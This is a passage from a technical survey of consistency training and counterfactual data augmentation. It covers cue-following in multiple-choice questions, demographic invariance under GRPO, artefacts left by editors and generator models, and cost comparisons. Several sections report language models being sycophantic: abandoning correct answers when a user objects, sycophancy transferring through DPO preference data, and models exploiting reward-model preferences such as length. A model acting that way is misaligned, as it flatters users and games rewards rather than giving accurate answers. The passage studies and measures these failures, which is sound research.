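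In the next table, the first two columns give the percentage of correct cues the model followed before and after training, with the cue placed before the options. These columns include only questions that the model answered wrongly without a cue both before and after training. The last two columns give the percentage reduction in following wrong cues on questions the model could answer, with the cue placed before the question and at the end of the prompt, respectively.

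| Model and method | Correct cue | Wrong cue | Reduction, cue first | Reduction, cue last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, output | 62 → 6 | 57 → 5 | 95.1 | 18.0 |
| Gemma, activation | 66 → 9 | 58 → 4 | 92.0 | 9.3 |
| Gemma, attention | 66 → 12 | 59 → 8 | 91.2 | 2.5 |
| Gemma, rate | 61 → 11 | 56 → 4 | 92.4 | 38.2 |
| Llama, output | 63 → 24 | 57 → 17 | 72.0 | −20.7 |
| Llama, activation | 66 → 18 | 57 → 15 | 92.5 | 7.1 |
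| Llama, attention | 66 → 21 | 56 → 17 | 92.0 | 5.4 |
| Llama, rate | 58 → 5 | 56 → 5 | 97.3 | 61.5 |

Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. However, the original models followed correct cues only 2 to 10 points more often than wrong ones on these questions, so training could not have destroyed much ability to tell them apart.

A model can also be selective by keeping its own answer when it knows the answer and accepting help when it doesn't. To measure this, Gupta and colleagues compared how much each method reduced correct-cue following on questions the model got wrong with how much it reduced wrong-cue following on questions the model got right. They would have counted a method as selective if the first reduction was at most half the second. In seven of the eight cases, the first was 1.1 to 1.4 times as large as the second. In the eighth, Llama with output consistency,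 it was 3.55 times as large, mainly because wrong-cue following barely changed. These ratios and the same-question comparison were exploratory, but the team had correctly predicted that every method would reduce the use of correct cues.

The effect also faded when the cue came after the answer options. New wordings made little difference if the cue stayed before the options, so position mattered more than phrasing. Llama with rate matching was the main exception. For Gemma with rate matching, the reduction for a cue at the end was only 10% under a stricter count that corrects for the preference it had developed for answering D. Without that correction, Gemma looks like another exception, because a model that answers D regardless of the cue will appear to resist cues for other letters.

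Earlier work had found a small set of attention heads through which cues affect the answer. To see what had changed inside the models, the team replaced these heads' activations with their values from the plain prompt. In the trained models, this corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by cues, while replacing random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Training had weakened the cue's effect, but the cue still acted through these heads. In models trained with activation or attention consistency, most of the change was in earlier layers, which suggests that less of the cue reaches these heads.

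### Why ignoring the cue minimises the loss

The correct answer does not appear in any of the four objectives. Output consistency is a clear example. If the original model gives answer *a* the probability $p_0(a)$ on the plain question, the expected loss with a cue is

$$-\sum_a p_0(a)\log p_\theta(a\mid \text{cue}),$$

which is lowest when $p_\theta(a\mid\text{cue})=p_0(a)$ for every answer. This is true whether the cue is right or wrong. Activations and attention patterns also match if the model processes the question as though the cue were absent, and so do the answer rates. A model that ignores the cue therefore minimises all four objectives.

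Adding correct cues to the training data does not change this. The cue was correct for 239 of the 1,213 training questions, but Gemma answered 144 of those incorrectly without the cue, so output consistency trained it to give wrong answers even when the cue was correct. The method also preserves whatever faults the model shows on plain prompts. Africa and Mani found in 2026 that consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

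Bayes' rule shows what a better target might look like. Suppose the model gives B a probability of 20% on a question with four options, and users who suggest an answer are right 80% of the time, with their errors spread evenly over the other three options. The suggestion should raise B to

$$\frac{0.2\times0.8}{0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.2/3}=75\%.$$

If the model had given B only 1%, the same suggestion should raise it to 11%. A model trained on such targets would defer when unsure and mostly keep its answer when confident. The suggestion should leave the model's probabilities unchanged only if users are right 25% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Ordinary consistency training is in effect designed for that case. It suited this dataset, where about 20% of the cues were correct, but it would not suit users who know their subject.

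Gupta and colleagues tried targets of this kind, assuming users were right 50% or 80% of the time. Another version used the correct labels to keep the model's correct answers, replace its wrong answers when the cue was right and drop the remaining examples. A further version kept the ordinary targets but varied the cue's position. The table gives the results for Gemma in percentage points.

| Targets for output consistency | Fall in following correct cues | Fall in following wrong cues | Ratio |
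|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own plain answer | 38.4 | 30.4 | 1.26 |
| Adjusted for users right 50% of the time | 30.8 | 23.4 | 1.32 |
| Adjusted for users right 80% of the time | 27.6 | 19.1 | 1.45 |
| Correct labels | 24.3 | 22.9 | 1.06 |
| Own plain answer, varied cue position | 66.8 | 53.4 | 1.25 |

The adjusted targets mostly weakened the whole effect, and none came near the ratio of one half. On Llama, neither the adjusted targets nor the correct labels clearly reduced wrong-cue following, possibly because small models often assign high probability to wrong answers, which makes their probabilities a poor guide to when they need help. Varying the cue's position fixed the problem with late cues on Gemma, raising the reduction for cues at the end of the prompt from 18% to 93%, but the model then ignored even more correct cues.

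Both models were small and answered with a single letter without reasoning first, so larger models that can check a suggestion might learn more from such targets. Rewarding correct answers instead of consistent ones may also help. Gupta and colleagues point to work by Qian Wang and others, who did this with cues that were correct half the time. Their models still performed well when the cue was right.

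### Labelling when a difference matters

The words "I believe the answer is B" don't show whether the user is right, but a request often shows whether other features matter. A person's race doesn't affect how to cook rice, while a request for notable female filmmakers needs a different answer from one for notable male filmmakers.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race (black or white) or gender (female or male). A language model labelled the pairs under a policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts. It classed 1,737 pairs as invariant, meaning that both prompts should get the same advice in the same tone, and 379 as dependent, meaning that the answers should differ. For the other 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, either approach was acceptable.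 The researchers acknowledge that these judgements are contestable.

They began with a model fine-tuned only on conversations that did not mention people. It treated the groups almost equally but was not very helpful. They then made it more helpful with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which favours responses that score above their group's average. Each group held 16 responses to one prompt, and GRPO standardised the reward model's scores within it:

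$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s+\varepsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ and *s* are the group's mean and standard deviation and ε is a small constant.

Standardising removes any bonus that the reward model gives to every response to a prompt, but not a preference for different answers to different people. Suppose that for a woman's question about her career, the reward model gives 6 to an answer that discusses gender barriers and 5 to one that doesn't. For a man's question, it gives these answers 7 and 8 respectively. The man's higher average disappears because the scores in each group become 1 and −1, but GRPO still makes the discussion of gender barriers more likely for women and less likely for men.

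The real reward model had both kinds of bias. Demir and colleagues scored identical responses under both prompts of each pair, and the scores averaged about 0.24 points higher under the white or male prompt. GRPO cancels this constant difference. Responses also scored higher under the prompt they had been written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. GRPO does not cancel this second bias, so training for helpfulness widened the differences between groups.

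### Comparing answers under the same prompt

The researchers tested four objectives for connecting the two prompts, *x* and *x′*. Response matching penalises differences between the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts, including harmless differences such as a changed pronoun.

The other three objectives compare rewards. Reward symmetrisation scores each response under both prompts, swapping words such as "she" and "he" where needed, and uses the average. Averaging lowers the reward for a response that scores well for only one group. But a response that scores 10 and 2 still averages 6, which beats one that scores 5 under both prompts.

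Reward expectation matching penalises the gap between the average rewards μ and μ′ that the model earns under the two prompts:

$$L=\tfrac12(\mu-\mu')^2.$$

If one group's average reward is higher, training lowers it and raises the other. This can fail because a Bradley-Terry model's rewards have no common scale across prompts. If every response under one prompt scored 2 points higher, two sets of equally good answers could have averages of 5 and 7, and closing that gap would make the answers less equal.

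The last objective solves this by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. Let *y* be a response to *x*, *y′* a response to *x′*, and τ the rule that swaps the demographic words. The loss is

$$L=\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]-\mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2.$$

Any constant attached to a prompt now appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels. In the example, both sets would average 5 under one prompt and 7 under the other, so the loss would be zero. A zero loss doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because two groups could receive different advice that earns the same average reward. The swapping rule also leaves names unchanged.

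### Multiple-choice tests and open answers

Ordinary GRPO ended with the largest gap between groups on DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions about people. It also had the lowest accuracy on questions that called for equal treatment. When language models judged the open-ended answers, its scores fell on all four measures: substance, tone, assumed ability and unsolicited comments about the person's group.

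All four objectives reduced these harms while keeping most of the gain in helpfulness. Scoring both answers under the same prompt gave the best results with the judges. But the differences still grew under every objective, though more slowly, and none restored the starting model's invariance.

Some multiple-choice tests did not detect the bias. On BBQ, a standard test of social bias, even a model trained with ordinary GRPO appeared less biased than the starting model. Models trained with response matching did well on multiple-choice tests but much worse on open answers. When asked about the role of a "male change management executive", one such model described strategy and risk and said that gender doesn't matter. For a female executive, it added duties such as promoting gender inclusion.

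The average difference in next-token probabilities for that pair was only 0.007, on a scale that runs to 0.69, but small differences accumulate over a long answer. If each token had a 1% chance of making the two answers diverge, 98% of 400-token answers would diverge at some point, whereas there is only one chance to diverge on a multiple-choice question.

The judges' scores are noisy. Each judge saw one response at a time and had to imagine how the model would have answered the other prompt. On invariant pairs, all three judges gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was only 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

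Demir and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of prompts, applying the invariance objectives only to pairs labelled invariant. Ordinary GRPO lowered the judges' scores on dependent pairs. With the objectives, scores stayed close to the starting level, and the models still used demographic information when needed. The same-prompt objective also improved open-ended answers to invariant pairs. However, the model trained with it answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly when the right answer required treating groups differently, and its gap on DiscrimEval grew as large as under ordinary GRPO.

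## When do these objectives learn artefacts of the data instead?

The invariance objectives for race and gender required someone to decide when two prompts should get the same answer. Other methods require similar decisions, such as which features to edit, how to word the edits, which model writes them and which differences to treat as irrelevant. These decisions create patterns in the training data, and a model can learn them instead of the intended lesson.

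### Causal features that nobody edited

A reviewer can express an opinion in several ways, and an editor who reverses the review may change only one of them. Suppose we add a second causal feature to the earlier two-feature example, so that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are causal, $x_s$ is spurious, and each equals the label plus independent noise of variance 1. Without edits, least squares gives each feature a weight of 1/4.

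Suppose the editors always flip the label by changing $x_1$ and never touch $x_2$. In the edited copies, $x_2$ and $x_s$ both still match the old label. Over the whole dataset, neither correlates with the label or with $x_1$, so the equations for the weights are

$$2w_1=1,\qquad 2w_2+w_s=0,\qquad w_2+2w_s=0.$$

The weights are (1/2, 0, 0). The model drops the unedited causal feature for the same reason it drops the spurious one. The table gives accuracy in per cent when the spurious correlation stays the same, disappears or reverses in deployment.

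| Training data | Weights on $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_s$ | Same | Absent | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 96 | 88 | 72 |
| Every edit changes $x_1$ only | 1/2, 0, 0 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Half the edits change $x_1$, half change $x_2$ | 2/7, 2/7, −1/7 | 84 | 91 | 95 |
| Every edit changes both | 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 92 | 92 | 92 |

Editing $x_1$ alone lowers accuracy from 88% to 84% if the spurious feature becomes uninformative, and helps only if the correlation reverses and has at least 27% of its original strength. Dividing the edits between the two causal features avoids this loss, but the spurious feature then gets a negative weight because the causal features disagree in each edited copy and the spurious feature always agrees with the unedited one.

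Joshi and He prove a general version, in which error is the mean squared gap between a model's output and that of an ideal model that uses every causal feature and no spurious ones. The spurious features are as strong in total as the causal ones in training, but uninformative at test time. Proposition 1 states that incomplete edits do worse than no edits if the edited features supply less than (1 + √13)/6, or about 77%, of the causal signal, measured by squared means. The published proof omits the correlation between edited and unedited causal features, which arises because both depend on the label. Including it gives an error of (1 − *m*)/(2(1 + *m*)), where *m* is the edited features' share of the causal signal. The error with no edits is 1/6, so the threshold should be 50%.

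To look for this in real text, Joshi and He sorted the human edits from the 2019 inference data by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on edits of every type. They compared it with a baseline trained on 1,400 unedited examples.

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrases replaced | Quantifiers | Negations | Deletions |
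|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

A model trained on insertions was 7.4 points worse than the baseline on word replacements and 14 points worse on negations. Training on phrase replacements hurt performance less, which Joshi and He attribute to the breadth of that category.

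The results in their appendix are milder. When they repeated the experiment on five different samples of the data, word replacements beat the unedited baseline on all six tests, and only insertions still did harm. When edits made up just 10% of a set of 7,000 examples, no type of edit lowered accuracy on any test by more than 1.5 points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, replacing words in 7% of the examples improved accuracy on every type of edit. The unedited examples presumably keep the model using the other causal features. *PairCFR*'s contrastive loss was meant to do the same through the training objective.

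More varied edits also help. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added one type of edit at a time, starting with insertions. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose with the number of types. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) calls the neglect of unedited features the "myopia phenomenon" and describes it as inevitable. That seems too strong, since little harm remained when edits were a small share of the data.

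### Editors' habits become new cues

People who edit hundreds of sentences reuse a few easy changes. In the inference data, most hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't" were already contradictions, and Joshi and He found that adding the edited examples increased that share. They then tested models on negated hypotheses that were not contradictions. On examples from MultiNLI, accuracy was 63.3% after training on unedited data and 55.7% after training with the edits. On artificial examples ending in "and false is not true", it fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

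Tests of hypothesis-only classifiers in 2019 showed that the same edits had made hypotheses much less predictive of the label overall. So one round of editing can weaken many cues and strengthen another. The edits also increased the share of entailments among pairs in which the premise contained over 90% of the hypothesis's words. How this affected the models is unclear, because they scored below 10% on the HANS examples designed to expose reliance on word overlap, whether or not their training data included the edits.

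*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to detect such cues. It defines a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as one word, gives any information about the label. On this view, even "amazing" should not predict a positive review, because a competent reader would check the context for negation or sarcasm.

They model an editor's or annotator's bias as a habit of discarding examples. Suppose "amazing" is equally common under both labels, but a writer discards a negative sentence containing it with probability *r* and draws a new one. The share of sentences with "amazing" that are positive then becomes

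$$P(\text{positive}\mid\text{amazing})=\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

With *r* = 0.2 this is 55.6%. To decide whether an observed share $\hat p$ differs from the unbiased share $p_0$, they compute

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where *n* is the number of times the word occurs. At 55.6%, *z* is 1.1 for 100 occurrences and 11 for 10,000. A larger dataset collected in the same way doesn't reduce the bias, but makes it easier to detect and to learn.

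The test flagged ordinary words in a standard inference dataset, such as "for" and "to" for the neutral label and "there" and "near" for entailment. Gardner and colleagues then gave a trained model single words on their own. The model's predicted probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words most strongly associated with that label than for the words least associated with it. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

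Gardner and colleagues derive a condition under which edits remove these cues. Suppose 80% of the reviews that contain "horror" are negative, and the editors keep that word. If the edits flip the label with probability *s*, the negative share among the edited reviews is 0.8(1 − *s*) + 0.2*s*, which is 50% only when *s* = 1/2. They therefore advise editors to reverse the label about half the time, regardless of which words they change. The proof assumes that features and edits are all independent of one another, which they say can't be true of real text.

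The condition fits their data. When experts edited BoolQ questions, 43% of the edits containing the median word changed the label, and almost no words in the edited questions still predicted the answer. Every edit to the film reviews reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many predictive words as the originals.

However, this condition applies to the edited set on its own. In a training set with equal numbers of original and edited reviews, always flipping the label makes (80 + 20)/2 = 50% of the reviews containing "horror" negative, while flipping it half the time makes 65% negative. When both sets are used together, the always-flip rule used in 2019 is therefore better for words that editors leave unchanged. It doesn't help with words that editors add, such as "not", because these additions have no match in the original reviews.

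Eisenstein replied to Gardner and colleagues in 2022 with the toy grammar behind the pizza and sushi examples. In that grammar, the dish, the negation and the adjective are all uninformative about the label only if exactly half the examples under each label are negated and the dish is unrelated to sentiment. A larger grammar has more such conditions, so almost every word in real text will predict the label to some extent. Many of these correlations are harmless, like the one between "delicious" and praise. He advises concentrating on words that predict the label even though changing them should not change it.

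Eisenstein's criterion does not settle how to treat negation, because adding "not" can change the label. Ravuru and Srivastava narrow the list further by checking which cues a trained model uses. On sentiment data, they found no feature that their classifiers relied on, and rebalancing the data around features that were only predictive did not help.

### Traces of the model that wrote the text

When a language model edits the text instead of a human, it tends to make unrequested changes, such as the spelling corrections that double rewriting cancels. In one test by Reber and colleagues, a rewrite meant to change only the first letter of a film review also corrected the spelling, which raised the review's reward from −7.6 to −5.6.

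Models can easily detect such traces. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Among four smaller models, accuracy was 96.3%, and it was still 91.4% when the prompt asked for plain text. Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the texts, so a final clean-up pass is unlikely to hide where an edit came from.

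An artefact of rewriting does the most harm when it always appears on the same side of a preference pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4o edit only the rejected response, so a reward model could lower its loss by penalising GPT-4o's style. Crome uses edits that improve answers as well as edits that worsen them, so the rewriter's style appears in both chosen and rejected responses.

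Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much such a difference reveals. They study preference data in which a larger model writes every chosen response and a smaller one writes every rejected response, with no judge. If a stylistic feature appears in a share $p_c$ of chosen responses and $p_r$ of rejected ones, the best guess from that feature alone is right with probability

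$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If the larger model writes the chosen responses and uses bullet points in 70% of them, while the smaller model writes the rejected responses and uses them in 40%, bullet points identify the chosen response 65% of the time. Averaging across subjects can hide this problem. If the gap is 30 points in mathematics and −30 in programming, bullet points predict nothing overall but still give 65% accuracy within each subject, and a model can tell the subjects apart.

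Curci and colleagues compared these single-pair datasets with one that used many models and a judge. Training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on the judged data raised its average benchmark score by 4.8 points from 38.75%, while single-pair data lowered it by 0.14 points on average. The judge could explain some of that difference, but using more generators without a judge also recovered part of the loss for most models, which supports the explanation based on style. Mixing generators can't remove a stylistic feature that better models generally share, such as greater length.

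A model can also inherit a behaviour that never appears in the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, using 1,000 factual questions and 11 objections such as "Are you sure?" For OLMo-3-7B, the rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after.

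In half of the DPO data, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The larger model gave way 22.5 times as often as the smaller. A model trained on this half alone gave way 35% of the time, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced this to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of generators, the log ratio of the two generators' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

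The responses looked harmless. A language-model judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples did not reduce the behaviour, so checking pairs one at a time would not have caught the problem.

Most of the effect seems to come from comparing good and bad responses. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other methods that use both good and bad responses produced at least as large an increase as DPO. Data from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 choosing the winners, also produced less than half of the full increase. Blank and colleagues recommend using generators with similar rates of sycophancy. The trained models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.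 The test covered only answers that were right at first, so a model could score 0.6% either by sensibly resisting pressure or by never accepting a correction.

### When the causal assumption is wrong

Well-written edits can also mislead a model if their designer misjudged how a feature affects the label. Joshi and colleagues argue that features the label partly depends on, such as the word "not", are more common in language tasks than purely irrelevant ones. Training a model to be fully invariant to such a feature would be wrong, and so would training it to treat the feature as decisive.

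Classifiers for sexism and hate speech illustrate the second error. An editor can make a sexist post harmless by replacing "women" with "people". A classifier trained on the pair may learn that the word "women" makes a post sexist, although most posts about women are not. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested whether this happens. They trained models on original posts or on a mixture of original and edited ones, then tested them on posts that mention gender or identity. The table gives BERT's error rates in per cent, without and with edited training data. HateCheck is a set of test cases written for hate speech classifiers.

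| Task and test set | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism, social media posts | 16 → 37 | 64 → 33 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32 → 49 | 57 → 41 |
| Hate speech, social media posts | 36 → 43 | 44 → 24 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24 → 8 | 35 → 13 |

In three of the four rows, the edits made BERT flag more harmless posts. They also made it miss fewer harmful ones, and the combined score (F1) rose every time. Part of the change is therefore that BERT became more likely to flag any post that mentions identity. That is still a serious fault in a moderation system, because it can silence people who describe their own experience of abuse.

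The kind of edit may explain the exception in the last row. More than half of the hate speech edits changed emotional words, and the model trained on them correctly classified sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as not hateful. On HateCheck, training on edits to identity terms produced the most false alarms for both tasks. For hate speech, mixing these edits with others, such as added negations, reduced false alarms without lowering F1.

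An assumption can also lead to a correction in the right direction but of the wrong size. Reber and colleagues examined a reward model whose developers had tried to reduce several biases of an earlier model, including a preference for longer responses. Their estimates suggest that this preference weakened less than it appeared to, and that the new model may have begun to penalise complexity.

Preference pairs in which the loser always has more of a feature can also overshoot, as the earlier DPO example showed, so their share of the data has to be set precisely. By the equilibrium formula, the spurious weight in that example starts at 0.020, reaches zero when such pairs make up 1.5% of the data, and is −0.047 at 5%, a stronger bias than the original in the opposite direction. The same share of balanced ties would lower it only to 0.019.

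Too strong a push towards invariance has a different cost, as when consistency training made assistants ignore correct suggestions along with wrong ones.

### Tests that expose each failure

Feder and colleagues divide tests on edited text into two kinds, and a model should pass both. Invariance tests change something irrelevant and check that the output stays the same. Sensitivity tests make a small change that should flip the label and check that the output changes to match.

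| Possible failure | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Some causal features were never edited | Sensitivity tests on types of edit absent from training | Lower accuracy than a model trained without edits |
| Editors' habits became cues | Examples where the cue appears but its usual label is wrong | The model predicts that label more often than when the cue is absent |
| The generator left a trace | A classifier that sees only style and guesses which response was chosen | Accuracy well above 50% |
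| A behaviour passed from the generators | The same behavioural test on the generators and the trained model | The trained model moves towards the chosen responses' generator |
| A relevant feature was treated as decisive or irrelevant | Harmful and harmless texts that both contain the feature | Errors concentrated in one of the two groups |
| The correction overshot | Equally good responses with and without the feature | A consistent preference for the version without it |

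These tests should measure the model's outputs on new text. Swapping activations inside the model is not a substitute, because the parasite features described earlier can make a swap succeed even when the model doesn't use the feature.

Test edits can leave traces too, so they need a control. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) uses a placebo edit. To test whether a detector relies on formatting, the study gives machine-written documents the typical formatting of human ones and records how far the detector's "machine" score falls. It then repeats this with formatting typical of machine-written documents, which is the placebo, and subtracts the second fall from the first. If the score falls by 0.30 with human formatting and by 0.10 with the placebo, 0.20 is due to the human formatting and the rest to the editing itself.

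## Do these methods beat simpler training at equal cost?

Training on edited examples, like testing with them, needs a control. Adding them also enlarges the training set, and a larger set often helps regardless of what it contains.

In a fair comparison, the model trained without edits gets as many examples as the model trained with them, or as many as the same money would buy. Both models also get the same amount of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found little benefit from invariant risk minimisation when tuning was equal. The test texts should not come from the editing process, because a model can learn the patterns that editing introduces, and the result should hold over several random seeds. The hotel experiment with ties controlled for quantity by comparing informative ties with an equal number of uninformative ones.

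### Human edits against the same amount of ordinary data

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran such a comparison on the human-edited inference data from 2019. They trained RoBERTa on three datasets:

- the 1,700 original examples that the editors had started from
- 8,300 examples, made up of those originals and their edited versions
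- 8,300 unedited examples from the same source, which they sampled five times

Each round of training consisted of 20 runs with randomly chosen learning rates, batch sizes and seeds. The main test was MultiNLI, whose 20,000 validation examples come from ten other sources of text.

The edits improved on the 1,700 originals alone but gave no advantage over 8,300 unedited examples, so most of their benefit probably came from having more data. Huang and colleagues suggest that variety of language explains the result. The originals contained 21,500 different four-word sequences, the edited set 42,500 and the unedited set 60,200. An edit repeats most of the sentence it changes, so it adds less new language than a fresh example.

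They also used challenge sets that target particular weaknesses. Models trained on the edited and unedited sets did about equally well in most categories. The exception was a negation test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. On this test, models trained on the edited set did worse than those trained on the unedited set, and worse even than those trained on only the 1,700 originals in the edited set. Joshi and He later found the same weakness on this test.

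Results on MultiNLI may underestimate the benefit of the edits. MultiNLI was collected in much the same way as the training data, so many of the same shortcuts probably still work on it. In the earlier two-feature example, edits improved accuracy only after the spurious feature had lost nearly 60% of its strength. Training on the edited set could have compared better on a test where the shortcuts failed, although the edits hurt performance on the negation test, which was such a test.

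### What an edit costs

Equal numbers are the wrong comparison if an edit costs less than a new example. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, instead fixed the budget. They had crowd workers edit BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, and expanded 4,000 questions to 17,000. If a new question costs 1 unit and an edit costs *r*, a budget *b* buys

$$C=\frac{b}{1+(c-1)r}$$

groups of *c* questions, each containing one original and its edits. The table shows what 1,500 units buy with groups of four.

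| Cost of an edit, relative to a new question | Groups | Total questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 375 | 1,500 |
| 0.6 | 536 | 2,143 |
| 0.33 | 750 | 3,000 |

With no edits, the same budget always buys 1,500 questions.

When an edited question cost as much as a new one, replacing new questions with edits made no difference on two of the three test sets. Khashabi and colleagues describe the edited data as competitive, while Huang and colleagues describe the same results as similar or worse. When an edit cost 0.33 times as much as a new question, models trained on the edited data did about 10% better on questions that experts had edited and 5% better on yes-or-no questions from another dataset. The second test had only 260 questions, so 5% is about 13 questions. For a cost ratio of 0.6, Khashabi and colleagues report gains of 9% and 4.5% in their introduction but 3% to 5% in a figure caption.

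The ratio of 0.33 compares the 20 cents paid for each edited question with the 60 cents the researchers assumed a new one would cost. Kaushik and colleagues had paid 65 cents per revision, and at that price editing would be worthwhile only if new examples were much more expensive. The BoolQ workers also kept editing until a trained model had low confidence in its answer, so some of the benefit may have come from choosing difficult questions.

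Language models have since made edits almost free. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025), GPT-4o produced 29,000 validated examples for $77.83, or about a quarter of a cent each, which is roughly a seventy-fifth of what a BoolQ edit cost. The comparison is inexact, because each example paired a false answer with an invented passage supporting it, which is a different task from minimally editing a review.

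This weakens the old argument that edits are too expensive. But a language model can write new examples just as cheaply, so the ratio *r* returns to about 1 and edits don't regain their cost advantage. An edit may cost slightly more, since a person or model has to check that only the intended feature changed. The case for edits now depends on how much a model learns from each one.

### Recent comparisons

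Several recent studies add edited examples to a fixed set of originals and compare the resulting model with one trained on the originals alone. *Truth or Twist?* (2025), for instance, trains BERT on 500 examples with and without their edited versions. A gain in this design could come from the edits or from the extra data.

Extra data does not always help. In *Macro* (2026), which generates edits in several languages, one source of edits improved accuracy on both datasets and another lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, validated edits raised ordinary accuracy only from 87.2% to 88.4%, but raised accuracy on counterfactual test pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%. Edits based on a word list raised accuracy on those pairs to only 64.1% and slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. Edit quality evidently matters, but the largest gain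 came on the kind of text the method had added to the training data.

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) avoided that last problem. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge whether a single response meets a criterion, such as being free of hallucination. For each training response, one language model wrote a version that should get the opposite verdict, and another checked the pair in both orders. The researchers then trained the judge on both the original task and choosing between the two versions. They tested it only on ordinary single responses.

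The judge's F1 score, averaged over six criteria, was 87.9 without the pairs and 90.4 with them. Both versions had the same choice of learning rates and weight decay. But adding the pairs increased the training set from 6,872 rows to 13,156, and both versions made four passes over their data, so the judge with pairs trained for nearly twice as many steps. Each version was trained with a single seed. A control with 6,284 more ordinary rows in place of the pairs would show how much of the 2.5-point gain came from the pairs.

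The correctness test, one of the six, also favoured the pairs, because a question could appear in training with its true answer and in the test with its false one. A judge trained only on single responses could learn to associate the question itself with "correct", whereas the pairs showed the same question with both verdicts. The gain on this criterion was 3.3 points.

A second comparison in the study did hold the data constant. The researchers trained separate models on single responses and on pairs, then averaged their weights. This scored 86.6, below training on single responses alone. Their explanation is that joint training gives each kind of data influence where its loss is most sensitive. For one weight, with best values $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ under the two losses and curvatures $h_1$ and $h_2$, joint training settles at

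$$\theta=\frac{w h_1\theta_1+(1-w)h_2\theta_2}{w h_1+(1-w)h_2},$$

where *w* is the share of single responses. If the best values are 1 and 0, the single-response loss curves four times as sharply and *w* is one half, joint training gives 0.8 and plain averaging gives 0.5. The result supports joint training as a way to use pairs, but leaves open whether pairs are better than more ordinary data.

### Would a larger model solve the problem anyway?

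Developers would not need special objectives if larger models trained on more varied data stopped relying on spurious features. The main argument that they would not stop is that models cannot observe some relevant variables, such as which website a review came from. Suppose 90% of reviews with exclamation marks are positive on one website and 30% on another. A model that cannot distinguish the sites, and is trained on equal numbers of these reviews from each, does best by predicting 60%, which is wrong for both sites however much data there is. Adding reviews from the site where the model will be used helps only if the training mixture matches that site or the model can identify it.

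A larger model may well recognise which site a text came from, since vocabulary and layout often reveal it, and could then predict 90% or 30% as appropriate. But it still wouldn't have learned what exclamation marks mean on a third site.

Another reply is that training text describes causes as well as correlations. People learn most of their science from books rather than their own experiments, and a language model might do the same. It might also stop relying on shallow patterns as it improves, because one true mechanism can replace many rules of thumb. Both replies are plausible for pretraining. Fine-tuning is a harder case, since a model that has learned that length doesn't make an answer correct can still get a higher reward by writing more. Further fine-tuning in the setting where the model will be used could correct this, or could teach it the shortcuts of that setting.

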